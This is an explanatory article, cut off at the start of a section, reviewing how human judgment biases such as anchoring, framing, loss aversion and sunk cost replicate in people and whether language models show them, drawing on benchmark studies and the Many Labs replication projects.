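# Which human judgment biases carry over into language models, and which do not

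## What a judgment bias is and how it is tested in people and in language models

A judgment bias is a systematic shift in judgment away from a stated standard, such as the laws of probability or the rule that equivalent questions deserve the same answer. Errors count as a bias when they lean in the same direction for the same reason, rather than scattering in every direction. Psychologists have catalogued such biases in people since the early 1970s, and in the last few years computer scientists have begun giving the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to produce text from enormous quantities of human writing and may have picked up any biases it carries. This matters because people now ask models for estimates, recommendations and verdicts on other people's work.

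### Heuristics and the standards they break

The modern study of judgment bias goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities using a small number of heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but err in predictable ways. One such shortcut is judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a type. In a well-known demonstration, participants read short personality sketches and estimated the probability that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group believed the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other believed the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The two groups gave essentially the same probabilities.

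Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the odds after reading a sketch should equal the odds before reading it, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. Both groups read the same sketches, so the evidence cancels when one compares them, and the first group's odds on "engineer" should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, times the second group's. People did use the proportions when they had no sketch to read, but when given an uninformative sketch, they answered 50% whatever the proportions were. They judged by resemblance instead of using the base rate, which is how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case.

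That experiment compares people's answers with probability theory, whereas a framing experiment tests whether their answers are consistent. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives the example of a treatment described as having either a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". The two descriptions are equivalent, so a preference that changes with the wording is inconsistent, whichever choice is better. In anchoring, a number people have just seen shifts their estimate, even though it is irrelevant and should make no difference. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 in the group that saw it stop at 65. Researchers can see this bias without knowing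 the true figure, so they can also test language models on questions that have no correct answer.

### Gigerenzer's objection

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, has disputed this programme since around 1990, mainly objecting to the standards it judges people by. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) complains that whenever people's judgments departed from the norm, Tversky and Kahneman blamed the mind and never the norm. Calculating the best option works in what he calls small worlds, such as roulette, where every possible outcome is known in advance. Most decisions that matter are made without that knowledge, and he thinks many supposed biases are useful habits in the settings people actually live in.

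Framing is one of his cases. A speaker who chooses to say "90% survive" over "10% die" is often hinting at something, and a listener who responds to the hint is reading between the lines, which is a skill. The engineers and lawyers are another. Participants heard that the experimenters had drawn the sketches at random from the pool, when in fact the experimenters had made them up. Gigerenzer and his colleagues repeated the study with a real urn and let people do the drawing themselves, and the neglect of base rates largely disappeared. He also reports that he and two co-authors searched more than a thousand articles on framing effects and other supposed errors for signs that these had cost anyone money, health or years of life, and found none. (He adds that some of the classic effects failed when other laboratories repeated the experiments.)

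Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996, defending their norms and accusing Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism", and the two camps never agreed. Gigerenzer's objection seems strongest where a question leaves room for interpretation, and weakest where the feature that sways people's answers is plainly meaningless, such as a number from a wheel of fortune spun in front of them.

### One question in two versions

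The standard test for a bias uses two versions of a question, a control and a treatment, that differ only in the feature meant to cause the bias. Experimenters often give the two versions to separate groups of people, because someone who saw both might notice the difference and make their answers consistent. The same language model can answer both versions, because each request can start from an empty conversation, with no memory of the other question.

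A model's answers also vary by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing each word. Near 0 it gives almost the same answer every time, while at 1 the answer can change from call to call. Some researchers set the temperature to 0 and ask once, while others leave the randomness in, ask many times and average the answers. Most researchers fix the answer scale in advance, as a list of numbered options, so that they can subtract one answer from another.

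The kind of model tested also matters. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text from a huge corpus. Post-training then uses example answers and human ratings to turn the model into an assistant. A bias could enter at either stage. Reasoning models are further trained to write out long working before they answer, and whether this working removes biases is an empirical question.

### A worked example

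The broadest benchmark of this kind comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. They built 30,000 pairs of questions covering 30 biases. They chose the biases mainly by how often management research mentions them. They wrote a template for each bias, invented 200 situations in which a manager has to make a decision, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o fill in the gaps in the templates. They checked 300 of the results by hand and found three with flaws that could spoil the test.

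In one anchoring item, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. In the control version, the model picks the manager's allocation from eleven options, ranging from 0% to 100%. The treatment version adds one question just before this, about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model answers the two versions in separate calls at temperature 0. It first reasons freely about the options, and a follow-up prompt then extracts its choice. The researchers reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests, since models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

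The simplest way to turn such a pair into a number comes from a later study. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 items from the benchmark, put them to seven newer models ten times per version at temperature 1, and scored each item as

s = k × (treatment mean − control mean) / (n − 1)

The two means are average option numbers, and n is the number of options. The factor k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected in people with the bias. Dividing by n − 1, the largest possible difference between the means, keeps the score between −1 and 1.

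In an invented example for the marketing manager, the control answers average option 4.2 over ten calls, which corresponds to 32% of the budget. The treatment answers average option 6.7, or 57%. With eleven options and k = +1, the score is (6.7 − 4.2) / 10 = 0.25, which means the question about 87% moved the average answer up by a quarter of the scale. If the treatment answers had averaged 3.2 instead, the score would have been −0.10.

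Malberg and colleagues' own score, in its usual form, divides the difference by the larger of the two answers, so a one-point move counts for more at the low end of the scale. On a seven-point scale, a move from option 1 to option 2 counts as 0.50, and a move from 6 to 7 counts as 0.14. Kraishan's version gives both moves 0.17. So one can compare the signs of the scores across the two papers, but not their sizes.

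Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models current in 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. On average, the models scored 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains). Scores for many of the 30 biases were close to zero. Two were strongly negative: −0.42 for the preference for the status quo and −0.69 for the disposition effect, the habit of selling investments that have risen and keeping those that have fallen.

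The paper also includes a baseline that picks options at random. Its signed scores average about zero, as expected, because random answers contain no systematic shift. But the paper also ranks models by absolute score, which ignores the sign, and there the random baseline gets 0.54 while every real model falls between 0.30 and 0.40. With one answer per version, noise in a single test looks exactly like bias, and only the signed average over many tests separates them, so a ranking by absolute score is hard to interpret. Repeated sampling helps with this, but it is no substitute for more questions. Kraishan has five items per bias and so treats each bias as five independent observations, however many calls were made.

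Gigerenzer's objection applies here as well. A manager who is asked "do you intend to allocate more than 87%?" might reasonably infer that somebody considers a figure near 87% normal. People had no reason to infer this from the wheel of fortune, which was visibly random. Kraishan deals with the problem by defining "bias" as susceptibility to the manipulation, without judging which of the two answers was better. This is defensible, but the claim that the added feature is irrelevant still depends on the judgment of whoever designed the item.

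### Counting biased answers

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and collected over 2.8 million responses. The team wrote 220 scenario templates with help from psychologists, filled in each one 25 ways, and posed every scenario at five levels of detail. The models replied in free text. A program identified which answer each reply favoured, and the team classed the answers as biased, unbiased or unrelated. Models gave bias-consistent answers in 17.8 to 57.3% of instances.

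The 57.3% and the score of 0.25 are different quantities, so comparing them doesn't show which bias is larger. The percentage has no control version to compare against, and choosing at random between two options would already give 50%. Suppose model A picks the "biased" option 60% of the time whether or not the biasing feature is present, so its shift is zero. Model B picks that option 5% of the time without the feature and 30% of the time with it. Its rate with the feature is half of model A's, but its shift is 25 percentage points.

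A bias rate also depends on which answer is labeled biased, and the paper's example items show how debatable that label can be. One item offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. Taking the sure coins counts as biased because the gamble is worth 150 coins on average, but ordinary caution would lead to the same choice. Another item describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress pants and a shirt, and asks which is the therapist. Choosing the person in the shirt counts as stereotyping. That choice is hard to call an error, because electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence and ignoring them would violate Bayes' rule.

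Rates are still useful for comparing results on the same items. Knipper and colleagues found that more detail in the prompt reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9%, but increased overattribution (explaining behaviour by character when circumstances might explain it) by up to 8.8%. A newer benchmark, *CogBias* (2026), avoids part of the difficulty. Each item has one version with the trigger and one without, and every task has a computable correct answer.

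### Transfer, amplification, absence and reversal

A human bias has transferred to a language model when the model shows it in the same direction as people do and the prompt doesn't name the experiment. If the prompt named the experiment, the model might recognise a famous study and simply reproduce its published result.

A model amplifies a bias when it shows the bias more strongly than people do on the same questions, so testing for amplification requires human answers to those questions. Malberg and colleagues compared the models they tested only with one another and with random choice. The 0.39 they report for anchoring could therefore be higher or lower than the result for real managers on the same items.

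A bias is absent when there is no reliable shift in either direction. An average near zero doesn't always mean this, because large opposite effects can cancel out. Malberg and colleagues report an average of 0.03 across all models for conservatism, the tendency to revise one's beliefs too little when new evidence arrives, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.44 and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 scored 0.60. A low score can also reflect incompetence. The smallest Llama model in the study had one of the lowest average scores, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of its tests.

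In a reversal, the feature that biases people reliably moves the model's answer in the opposite direction. The answer still depends on something that should not matter, so a reversal is no sign of better judgment. Kraishan found that only anchoring, of six biases tested, ran in the human direction. Framing was reliably reversed, on items from the same benchmark in which Malberg and colleagues had measured it at 0.41. Kraishan tested newer models, and the framing result rests on five items. Even so, the contrast suggests that any of these four labels should be applied to a bias in particular models on particular questions, not to the bias in general.

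### Described problems and experienced ones

Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, a tutorial for computational linguists. They object that studies of models often borrow one particular experimental set-up from psychology, and that this set-up affects how well people perform. They add that such studies often confuse effects with biases and overlook how an effect might be useful.

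Earlier work by Ralph Hertwig, the psychologist in that group, suggests which set-up they have in mind. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, analysed 604 experiments and found that written descriptions came to dominate the field after 1974. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards had participants watch poker chips drawn one at a time from one of two bags. They revised their estimate of which bag it was after every chip, and in some studies gave hundreds of estimates. They seemed roughly Bayesian, though too slow to change their minds. Kahneman and Tversky replaced the chips with a paragraph of text and asked for a single answer, and people now appeared to ignore base rates altogether. Lejarraga and Hertwig think the change of method is one important reason for the conflicting results, though probably not the only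 one. Morais and Hertwig, in *Experimental Methods Are Not Neutral Tools*, recommend using both kinds of experiment side by side.

Malberg and colleagues, Kraishan, and Knipper and colleagues all use descriptive experiments, in which the model reads a short text and makes one judgment without feedback. This is reasonable for comparing models with people, since most of the findings about people come from the same sort of question. These experiments are a weaker guide to how a model behaves in a long task where it sees the result of each step before taking the next, which is closer to Edwards's poker chip task. Morais and Hertwig insist that experimenters must show, rather than assume, that a finding carries over from one kind of experiment to the other. They were writing about people, but the same caution applies to models.

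## Which biases hold up across laboratories and countries

A language model can share a human bias only if people have that bias, so the human evidence needs checking first. Over the past fifteen years or so, psychologists have repeated many well-known experiments with new participants, and a good number of the published effects have shrunk or disappeared. Biases of judgment have replicated fairly well, but some failed to replicate, and several of those that did are much smaller than first reported.

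### The Many Labs projects

In Many Labs 1, Richard Klein and dozens of collaborators gave the same short computer session to 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. Their report, *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), covers 13 effects, including several judgment biases. To test the sunk cost effect (letting money already spent influence a decision), they asked participants to imagine holding a ticket to a football game on a freezing day. Participants were more inclined to go if they imagined having paid for the ticket than if they imagined getting it free. Another item was Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble for 600 patients. People tend to choose the sure option when the options are described in terms of lives saved, and the gamble when they are described in terms of deaths. In the anchoring items, participants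 saw a number that was clearly too high or too low before estimating a quantity such as the height of Mount Everest.

Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, including these three. Anchoring was among the largest effects, and it was larger than in the original study, perhaps partly because the organisers had simplified the task. Participants in the original study first judged whether the true figure was above or below the anchor, whereas the new participants were given the anchor as information and then made their estimate. Using a number that someone offers as information isn't obviously an error, so Gigerenzer's objection is somewhat persuasive here.

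An eleventh effect, in which imagining a meeting with someone from another group reduces prejudice, was significant in the expected direction in only four of the 36 samples. The remaining two did not replicate. Both were priming effects, in which a passing, irrelevant cue is meant to shift people's attitudes. Photographs containing an American flag did not make Americans more conservative, and a faint picture of banknotes behind the questions did not make people more supportive of the existing social order.

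*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested 28 findings with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the findings (54%) produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The median effect size, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two group means divided by the spread of the answers), was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications. Researchers have since given some of the same materials to language models.

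The effects for the judgment biases were above that median. In the less-is-better effect, people think a friend is more generous for giving a $45 scarf than a $55 coat, because the scarf is expensive for a scarf and the coat is cheap for a coat. The replication found d = 0.78, slightly above the original 0.69. False consensus, the tendency to think that one's own choice is the common one, had a d of 1.18 in one scenario and 0.95 in another. The framing item asked whether people would travel 20 minutes to save a few dollars. In the replication, 49% would do so for a cheap item and 32% for an expensive one, although the saving was the same. The effect was d = 0.40, compared with 1.08 in the original.

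The priming effects again failed to replicate. Unscrambling sentences about heat did not make people more concerned about global warming (d = −0.03). Copying out a story about an unethical act did not make cleaning products more appealing (d = 0.00 with 7,001 people, compared with d = 1.02 with 27 people in the original study).

Some judgment effects failed to replicate, not just priming effects. In a 1993 experiment on a custody dispute, the parent with more extreme good and bad points was the more popular choice both when people had to award custody and when they had to deny it. Klein and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.13). They also failed to confirm that people prefer a film star's kiss to $50 more often when both are unlikely than when both are certain (d = −0.08, compared with 0.74 in the original study of 40 participants). Calling a phone the P97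 instead of the P17 had almost no influence on forecasts of its sales (d = 0.04), so an incidental number does not seem to work as an anchor.

These failures affect how we interpret tests of language models. A model that showed the custody effect would match the 1993 paper's results more closely than it matched people's judgments, so the absence of the effect would not make a model less biased than people.

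### Differences between effects and between samples

Both projects also measured how much the results depended on who took part. They used the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when results within a group are much alike and close to 0 when they are no more alike than results from different groups. The correlation was 0.75 in Many Labs 1 and 0.78 in Many Labs 2 when results were grouped by effect, but only 0.005 and 0.004 when they were grouped by sample. So to predict a result, it helps to know which effect was tested, but where the experiment took place hardly matters.

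A correlation near zero for samples means that no sample showed generally larger effects than the others, but a country could still show a large effect for one finding and a small effect for another. Klein and colleagues therefore checked the 28 findings one at a time. Eleven, mostly among the largest effects, varied across samples by more than chance would explain, but the variation was usually small. They also compared countries that were more Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") with countries that were less so. Of the 14 effects that clearly replicated, 13 were similar in size in both groups. The exception concerned whether people associate the north or the south with wealth, which isn't a judgment bias.

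### Risky choices around the world

In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, people choosing between gambles treat outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give small probabilities too much weight. An international team later gave 17 of the 20 original items to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. In the pooled data, 16 of the 17 items showed the same pattern as in 1979.

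The results were slightly less consistent within individual countries, where 247 of 304 tests (81%) gave a significant effect in the original direction, and 77% of the effects were smaller than the original ones. Again, success rates varied more across items (15 to 100%) than across countries (69 to 94%). In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that the average patterns fit the theory.

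Ruggeri, Ashcroft-Jones and colleagues tested ten biases in nearly 5,000 people from 27 countries (*The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups*). To find out whether biased choices help keep people poor, they compared low-income adults with people who had grown up in disadvantaged households and done well since. The two groups, 1,458 people in all, did not differ significantly on any of the biases.

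The team's claim that there were no differences between countries deserves less weight. In the comparison of the two groups, Chile contributed 22 people, Romania 26 and Peru 32, too few to detect anything but a very large gap. Some gaps were very large. The team's regression coefficients imply that about 64% of low-income Americans showed loss aversion, compared with about 4% of low-income Greeks. A gap that large looks more like a fault in the translated question than a fact about Greece, but it is still hard to reconcile with "no differences".

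In a smaller study, *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, Anllo, Bavard and colleagues (2024) had 561 people learn the value of eight symbols by trial and error. The symbols came in fixed pairs. In a rich pair, one symbol gave 10 points 75% of the time and the other gave 10 points 25% of the time. In a poor pair the chances were the same, but the prize was 1 point. The experimenters then offered the symbols in new combinations.

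Suppose the choice is between the better symbol of a poor pair, worth 0.75 points on average, and the worse symbol of a rich pair, worth 2.5. Someone who has learned only that the first was "the good one" and the second "the bad one" will pick the first and lose 1.75 points on average. Choices in all 11 countries showed this dependence on context. Participants also chose between gambles with the odds and prizes written out, and in these choices their risk aversion differed significantly between countries. Anllo and colleagues conclude that culture influences choices from description more than choices from experience. This conclusion is tentative, since there were only about 50 people per country. But most tests of language models use written descriptions, so they may be using the kind of problem on which people vary more between countries.

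### Replications in India and Poland

Most of these projects recruited heavily from universities. *When Linda Meets Preeti* (Owsley, Hajimoladarvish and Laumas, 2023) tested 457 low-income adults in villages around Sonepat, in the Indian state of Haryana, and 457 students at an elite university in the same state. The researchers first rewrote most of the questions to replace references that local people might not recognise, because confused participants answer at random, which can hide a real bias. Nine of 11 tests, including a local version of the Linda problem (a test of probability judgment), showed a significant effect in the combined sample.

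Anchoring was practically identical in students and villagers, as was the decoy effect, in which adding an irrelevant third option changes the choice between the other two. Mental accounting, the habit of treating the same sum differently depending on how it is labelled, shifted the students' purchasing decisions by about 23 percentage points and the villagers' by about 3, which was indistinguishable from zero. On a test of whether attitudes to risk stay consistent when the odds change, 36% of students and 14% of villagers were inconsistent. Owsley and colleagues point to evidence that people who are short of money pay closer attention to small sums, which would explain the mental accounting result.

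Sobkow, Surowski and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual replication study of fifteen JDM effects*, tested 15 judgment and decision-making effects with 202 Polish-speaking volunteers recruited online. Undergraduates on a decision-making course helped to run the project. Seven effects replicated, five replicated in part and three failed to replicate. One that replicated was the sunk cost effect, tested with a problem about a project with a budget of 10 million dollars. Participants rated their likelihood of approving another million at an average of 42% when one million had already been spent, 53% when five million had, and 66% when nine million had. The amount already spent accounted for about 13% of the variation in answers, nearly the same as in the original 1990 study.

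Some of that effect may not be sunk cost. When nine of the ten million has been spent, the next million also finishes the project, which is a good reason to spend it. The football ticket scenario in Many Labs 1 doesn't have this problem, so it is cleaner evidence for sunk cost, although its participants only imagined being in the cold.

In both the Indian and the 27-country data, a person who shows one bias is not much more likely to show another. Ruggeri and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between their ten biases. In India, only five of 45 pairs of measures were significantly related, and chance alone would produce about two. If people have no general proneness to bias, a single "bias score" averaged over many tests probably doesn't measure one in language models either.

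### Pooled estimates and publication bias

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. That estimate tends to be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* (2023) corrected for this publication bias across a large collection of meta-analyses, and the typical effect fell from a correlation of 0.17 to 0.07. In Cohen's d, that is a drop from about 0.35 to 0.14. The corrected value is close to the median of 0.15 in Many Labs 2.

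*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 effect sizes and finds an average anchoring effect of 0.825 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d. The effect stays large after allowing for extensive publication bias. But nearly 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average doesn't describe any particular experiment very well. The effect is weaker or absent when the anchor number merely appears in the background, measures something other than the quantity in question, or is random.

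That last condition gives some support to Gigerenzer's objection. If random anchors have less influence, part of ordinary anchoring may be a reasonable response to a number that looks like a hint.

Other evidence suggests that the early results were too high. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell something, and found that later studies reported weaker and less consistent effects than early ones. Researchers can avoid publication bias in a new experiment by registering their plans in advance and reporting whatever happens. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* describes one such experiment, with 1,968 participants, in which anchoring was stronger when the anchors were more extreme and when people had to keep something else in mind.

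The framing effect in the disease problem depends a good deal on what the description leaves out. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023) reports that the effect disappeared in a 2001 experiment that spelled out both sides of the sure option ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will die"). In India, rewording a gamble as a loss shifted choices by 13 percentage points overall, but the 9-point shift among villagers alone was not statistically significant.

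### Loss aversion and the choice of participants

Who took part makes the most difference for loss aversion. Economists describe this bias with a coefficient, λ. Losing a given sum weighs λ times as much as gaining it, so a loss-averse person has a λ above 1. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955. An earlier, smaller meta-analysis of 19 studies found 1.31. Details of the questions also matter. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists five studies with 2,001 participants that presented symmetric gains and losses in random order and found no loss aversion for small amounts.

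Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a coin flip that would win them $10 or lose them $12. On average the flip loses a dollar. If small sums are worth their face value, it appeals only to someone for whom

½ × 10 − ½ × λ × 12 > 0,

which means a λ below 10/12, or about 0.83. Such a person gives losses less weight than gains, and Chapman and colleagues call them loss tolerant. Sixty percent of the sample took the bet. Among 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh, 28% did. Experts had predicted 31% for the students, which was very close, and 30% for the public, which was off by half.

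A general taste for gambling doesn't explain this, because only 39% of the same representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90. Longer series of questions, tailored to each person's earlier answers, gave similar results, with 47 to 57% of people in the representative samples being loss tolerant, compared with 16 to 32% of students. Within the representative samples, people with higher cognitive ability were more loss averse. Earlier surveys could easily have missed all this. One offered the public 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average, so it couldn't show whether people would accept a bet that did.

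Whether a language model "amplifies" loss aversion therefore depends on the comparison group. A model that accepted this coin flip 40% of the time would be less loss averse than the students but more loss averse than the American public.

The same caution applies to the other human studies, though with less evidence behind it. Two-thirds of the participants in the 19-country study had been to university, and their median age was 29. The Polish volunteers were 23.5 years old on average. Owsley and colleagues complain that studies outside the West usually test elite students, and even the villagers in their own study needed eight years of schooling to take part. Older people, rural people and people with little education are largely missing, and the loss aversion results suggest that leaving them out can change the findings.

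Sorted by how well they have held up in people so far, the main effects are as follows.

| Effect | Result in people | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust** | | |
| Anchoring on a number offered as a possible answer | Average of 0.825, still large after correction for publication bias | Many Labs 1; *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* |
| False consensus | d = 1.18 and 0.95 | Many Labs 2 |
| Less-is-better | d = 0.78 | Many Labs 2 |
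| Sunk cost | Replicated in both projects; 13% of variation in the Polish one | Many Labs 1; Sobkow and colleagues |
| Context-dependent value learned from experience | Present in all 11 countries | Anllo and colleagues |
| **Robust but smaller or conditional** | | |
| Prospect theory's choice patterns | 16 of 17 items, with most effects smaller than in 1979 | 19-country replication |
| Disease problem (lives saved or lost) | Replicated, but absent in an experiment that stated both sides of the sure option | Many Labs 1; *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* |
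| Travelling for a discount | d = 0.40, down from 1.08 | Many Labs 2 |
| Loss aversion | Mean λ of 1.955, but about half of Americans are loss tolerant | Brown and colleagues; Chapman and colleagues |
| Mental accounting | Clear in Indian students, absent in low-income villagers | Owsley and colleagues |
| **Failed** | | |
| Anchoring on a number in a product's name | d = 0.04 | Many Labs 2 |
| Choosing versus rejecting | d = −0.13 | Many Labs 2 |
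| Stronger pull of emotional prizes at long odds | d = −0.08 | Many Labs 2 |
| Flag and money priming | Near zero | Many Labs 1 |
| Heat and cleansing priming | d = −0.03 and 0.00 | Many Labs 2 |

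## Anchoring on an irrelevant number

Anchoring has replicated in people more reliably than almost any other judgment bias. Language models show it too, but the size of the effect varies widely between models and seems to depend on the model's confidence in its answer.

### The two-step question and the anchoring index

In the usual test, people first say whether a quantity is larger or smaller than some number, the anchor, and then estimate the quantity. In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of Berkeley students whether the Mississippi was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and asked another group the same about 2,000 miles. The median estimates were 300 miles after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one. Students who saw no anchor gave a median of 800.

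Jacowitz and Kahneman summarised such results with the anchoring index, which is the share of the distance between the two anchors that shows up in the estimates:

index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect on the estimates, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. For the Mississippi, the index is 1,200 / 1,930, or about 0.62.

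Many Labs 1 used a much larger sample. Participants were told either that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet or that it is lower than 45,500 feet. Their mean estimates were 11,800 and 34,500 feet, so the index is (34,500 − 11,800) / (45,500 − 2,000), or about 0.52. The same calculation gives 0.47 for the number of babies born in the United States each day, 0.41 for the population of Chicago, and 0.25 for the distance from San Francisco to New York. Americans probably have a better sense of that distance than of the number of births, so the order fits the idea that people rely more on an anchor when they know less about the subject, though four questions are too few to establish this.

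### Why people anchor

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust towards something more plausible, and stop too soon. Some judgments seem to work this way. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of guessing when George Washington was first elected president. People may start from 1776 and work forwards, and they typically end up around 1786 or 1787, a little short of the correct 1789. Here people choose the starting point themselves, and for a good reason. But Thorstad notes that for two decades, studies that traced people's thinking step by step found no sign of adjustment in experiments like the wheel of fortune, where somebody else supplies the number.

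Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested a prediction of this theory in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. If people move steadily away from the anchor, giving them less time should leave their estimates closer to it. Four studies with 898 participants in total did not confirm this. However, the anchoring effect did not appear in two of them, which used a visual scale or a choice between two options so that people could answer faster. Those two studies could hardly show whether time pressure makes anchoring stronger, so the evidence against the theory comes mostly from the other two.

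The main rival explanation is selective recall, which Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in 1997. Someone who considers whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles recalls facts consistent with a very long river, and those facts are still in mind when they make an estimate. But Adam Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they could not replicate one of the theory's key results. Psychologists are therefore much more certain that people anchor than of why they do, and a model that produces the same index as people may not be using the same process.

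### Estimation questions put to models

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, gave 11 models the two-step test on 60 questions from a new dataset called SynAnchors. One question asks how many fjords Norway has, and whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500. The model answers "higher" or "lower" and then gets the original question again in the same conversation. The researchers ran each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. They discarded the largest and smallest 15% of the answers and computed the index from the medians. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4.

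Another 40 questions came with a plainly irrelevant sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican in kilograms. For these questions, the researchers compared answers with and without the sentence. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was significant and the answers changed by more than 20% on average.

| Model | Anchoring index | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
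|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Huang and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual human range and conclude that most models anchor at least as much as people. Six of the 11 models do, and most of those six are small. GPT-4o and the two reasoning models fall below the human range. But the human figures come from other experiments with other questions, so they can't be used to show that any model amplifies the bias.

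Both scores also ignore direction, like the absolute scores by which Malberg and colleagues ranked their models. If a model's estimate for the pelican fell from 10 kg to 7 kg after the slot machine stopped on 114, the scores would be the same as if it had risen to 13 kg. So these results show that an irrelevant number changes small models' answers a good deal and the best models' answers only a little, but they don't show that the answers move towards the number.

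Some experiments use more relevant anchors. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o facts and expert opinions as hints. The stronger models still anchored, even when the prompt told them to ignore the hint or to reason step by step. An expert's opinion is normally a reason to change an estimate, so it would be odd to call changing an estimate in response a bias, but failing to ignore the hint when told to is more troubling.

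### Haggling over a price

Negotiators have long used anchoring on purpose, by opening with an extreme offer. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models haggle over 161 items from a dataset based on Craigslist, the classified advertising site. One model played the seller and the other the buyer, each with its own target price and a randomly assigned personality. In the baseline condition, neither side got advice about tactics. In another, the seller was instructed to start by asking for more than its target price. In a third, the seller had the same instruction and the buyer knew about it. Each condition had 322 negotiations of up to 20 turns.

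The researchers gave the buyer a score u, which is 1 if the buyer pays its own target price and 0 if it pays a price 70% of the way from there to the seller's target. One can turn this back into money:

price = buyer's target + 0.7 × (1 − u) × (seller's target − buyer's target)

In an invented case, a buyer hopes to pay $100 for a bicycle and the seller hopes to get $200. When Llama 3 played both sides, the buyer's average score was 0.42 at baseline, which corresponds to a price of about $141 in this case. When the seller opened with a high offer, the score fell to −0.21, or about $185. When the buyer knew about the tactic, the price came down only to about $171. GPT-4o buyers did worse in all three conditions, with prices of about $173 at baseline, $199 with the high offer and $195 when they knew about the tactic. GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern, and all the differences between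 conditions were statistically significant.

These effects are large, but they include more than anchoring. A seller instructed to open high may bargain harder for the rest of the conversation, which would give the buyer good reason to pay more. The opening offer is also relevant information about what the seller might accept. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the opening number by fixing the seller's later offers in advance and changing only the first one.

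Takenami and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and Qwen's QwQ, as buyers against the same seller. The high opening offer put these buyers at less of a disadvantage. The buyers' assigned personalities made no significant difference. Earlier numbers can also influence models in other tasks. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models changed their scores when the prompt included information about a previous score.

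### How sure the model is

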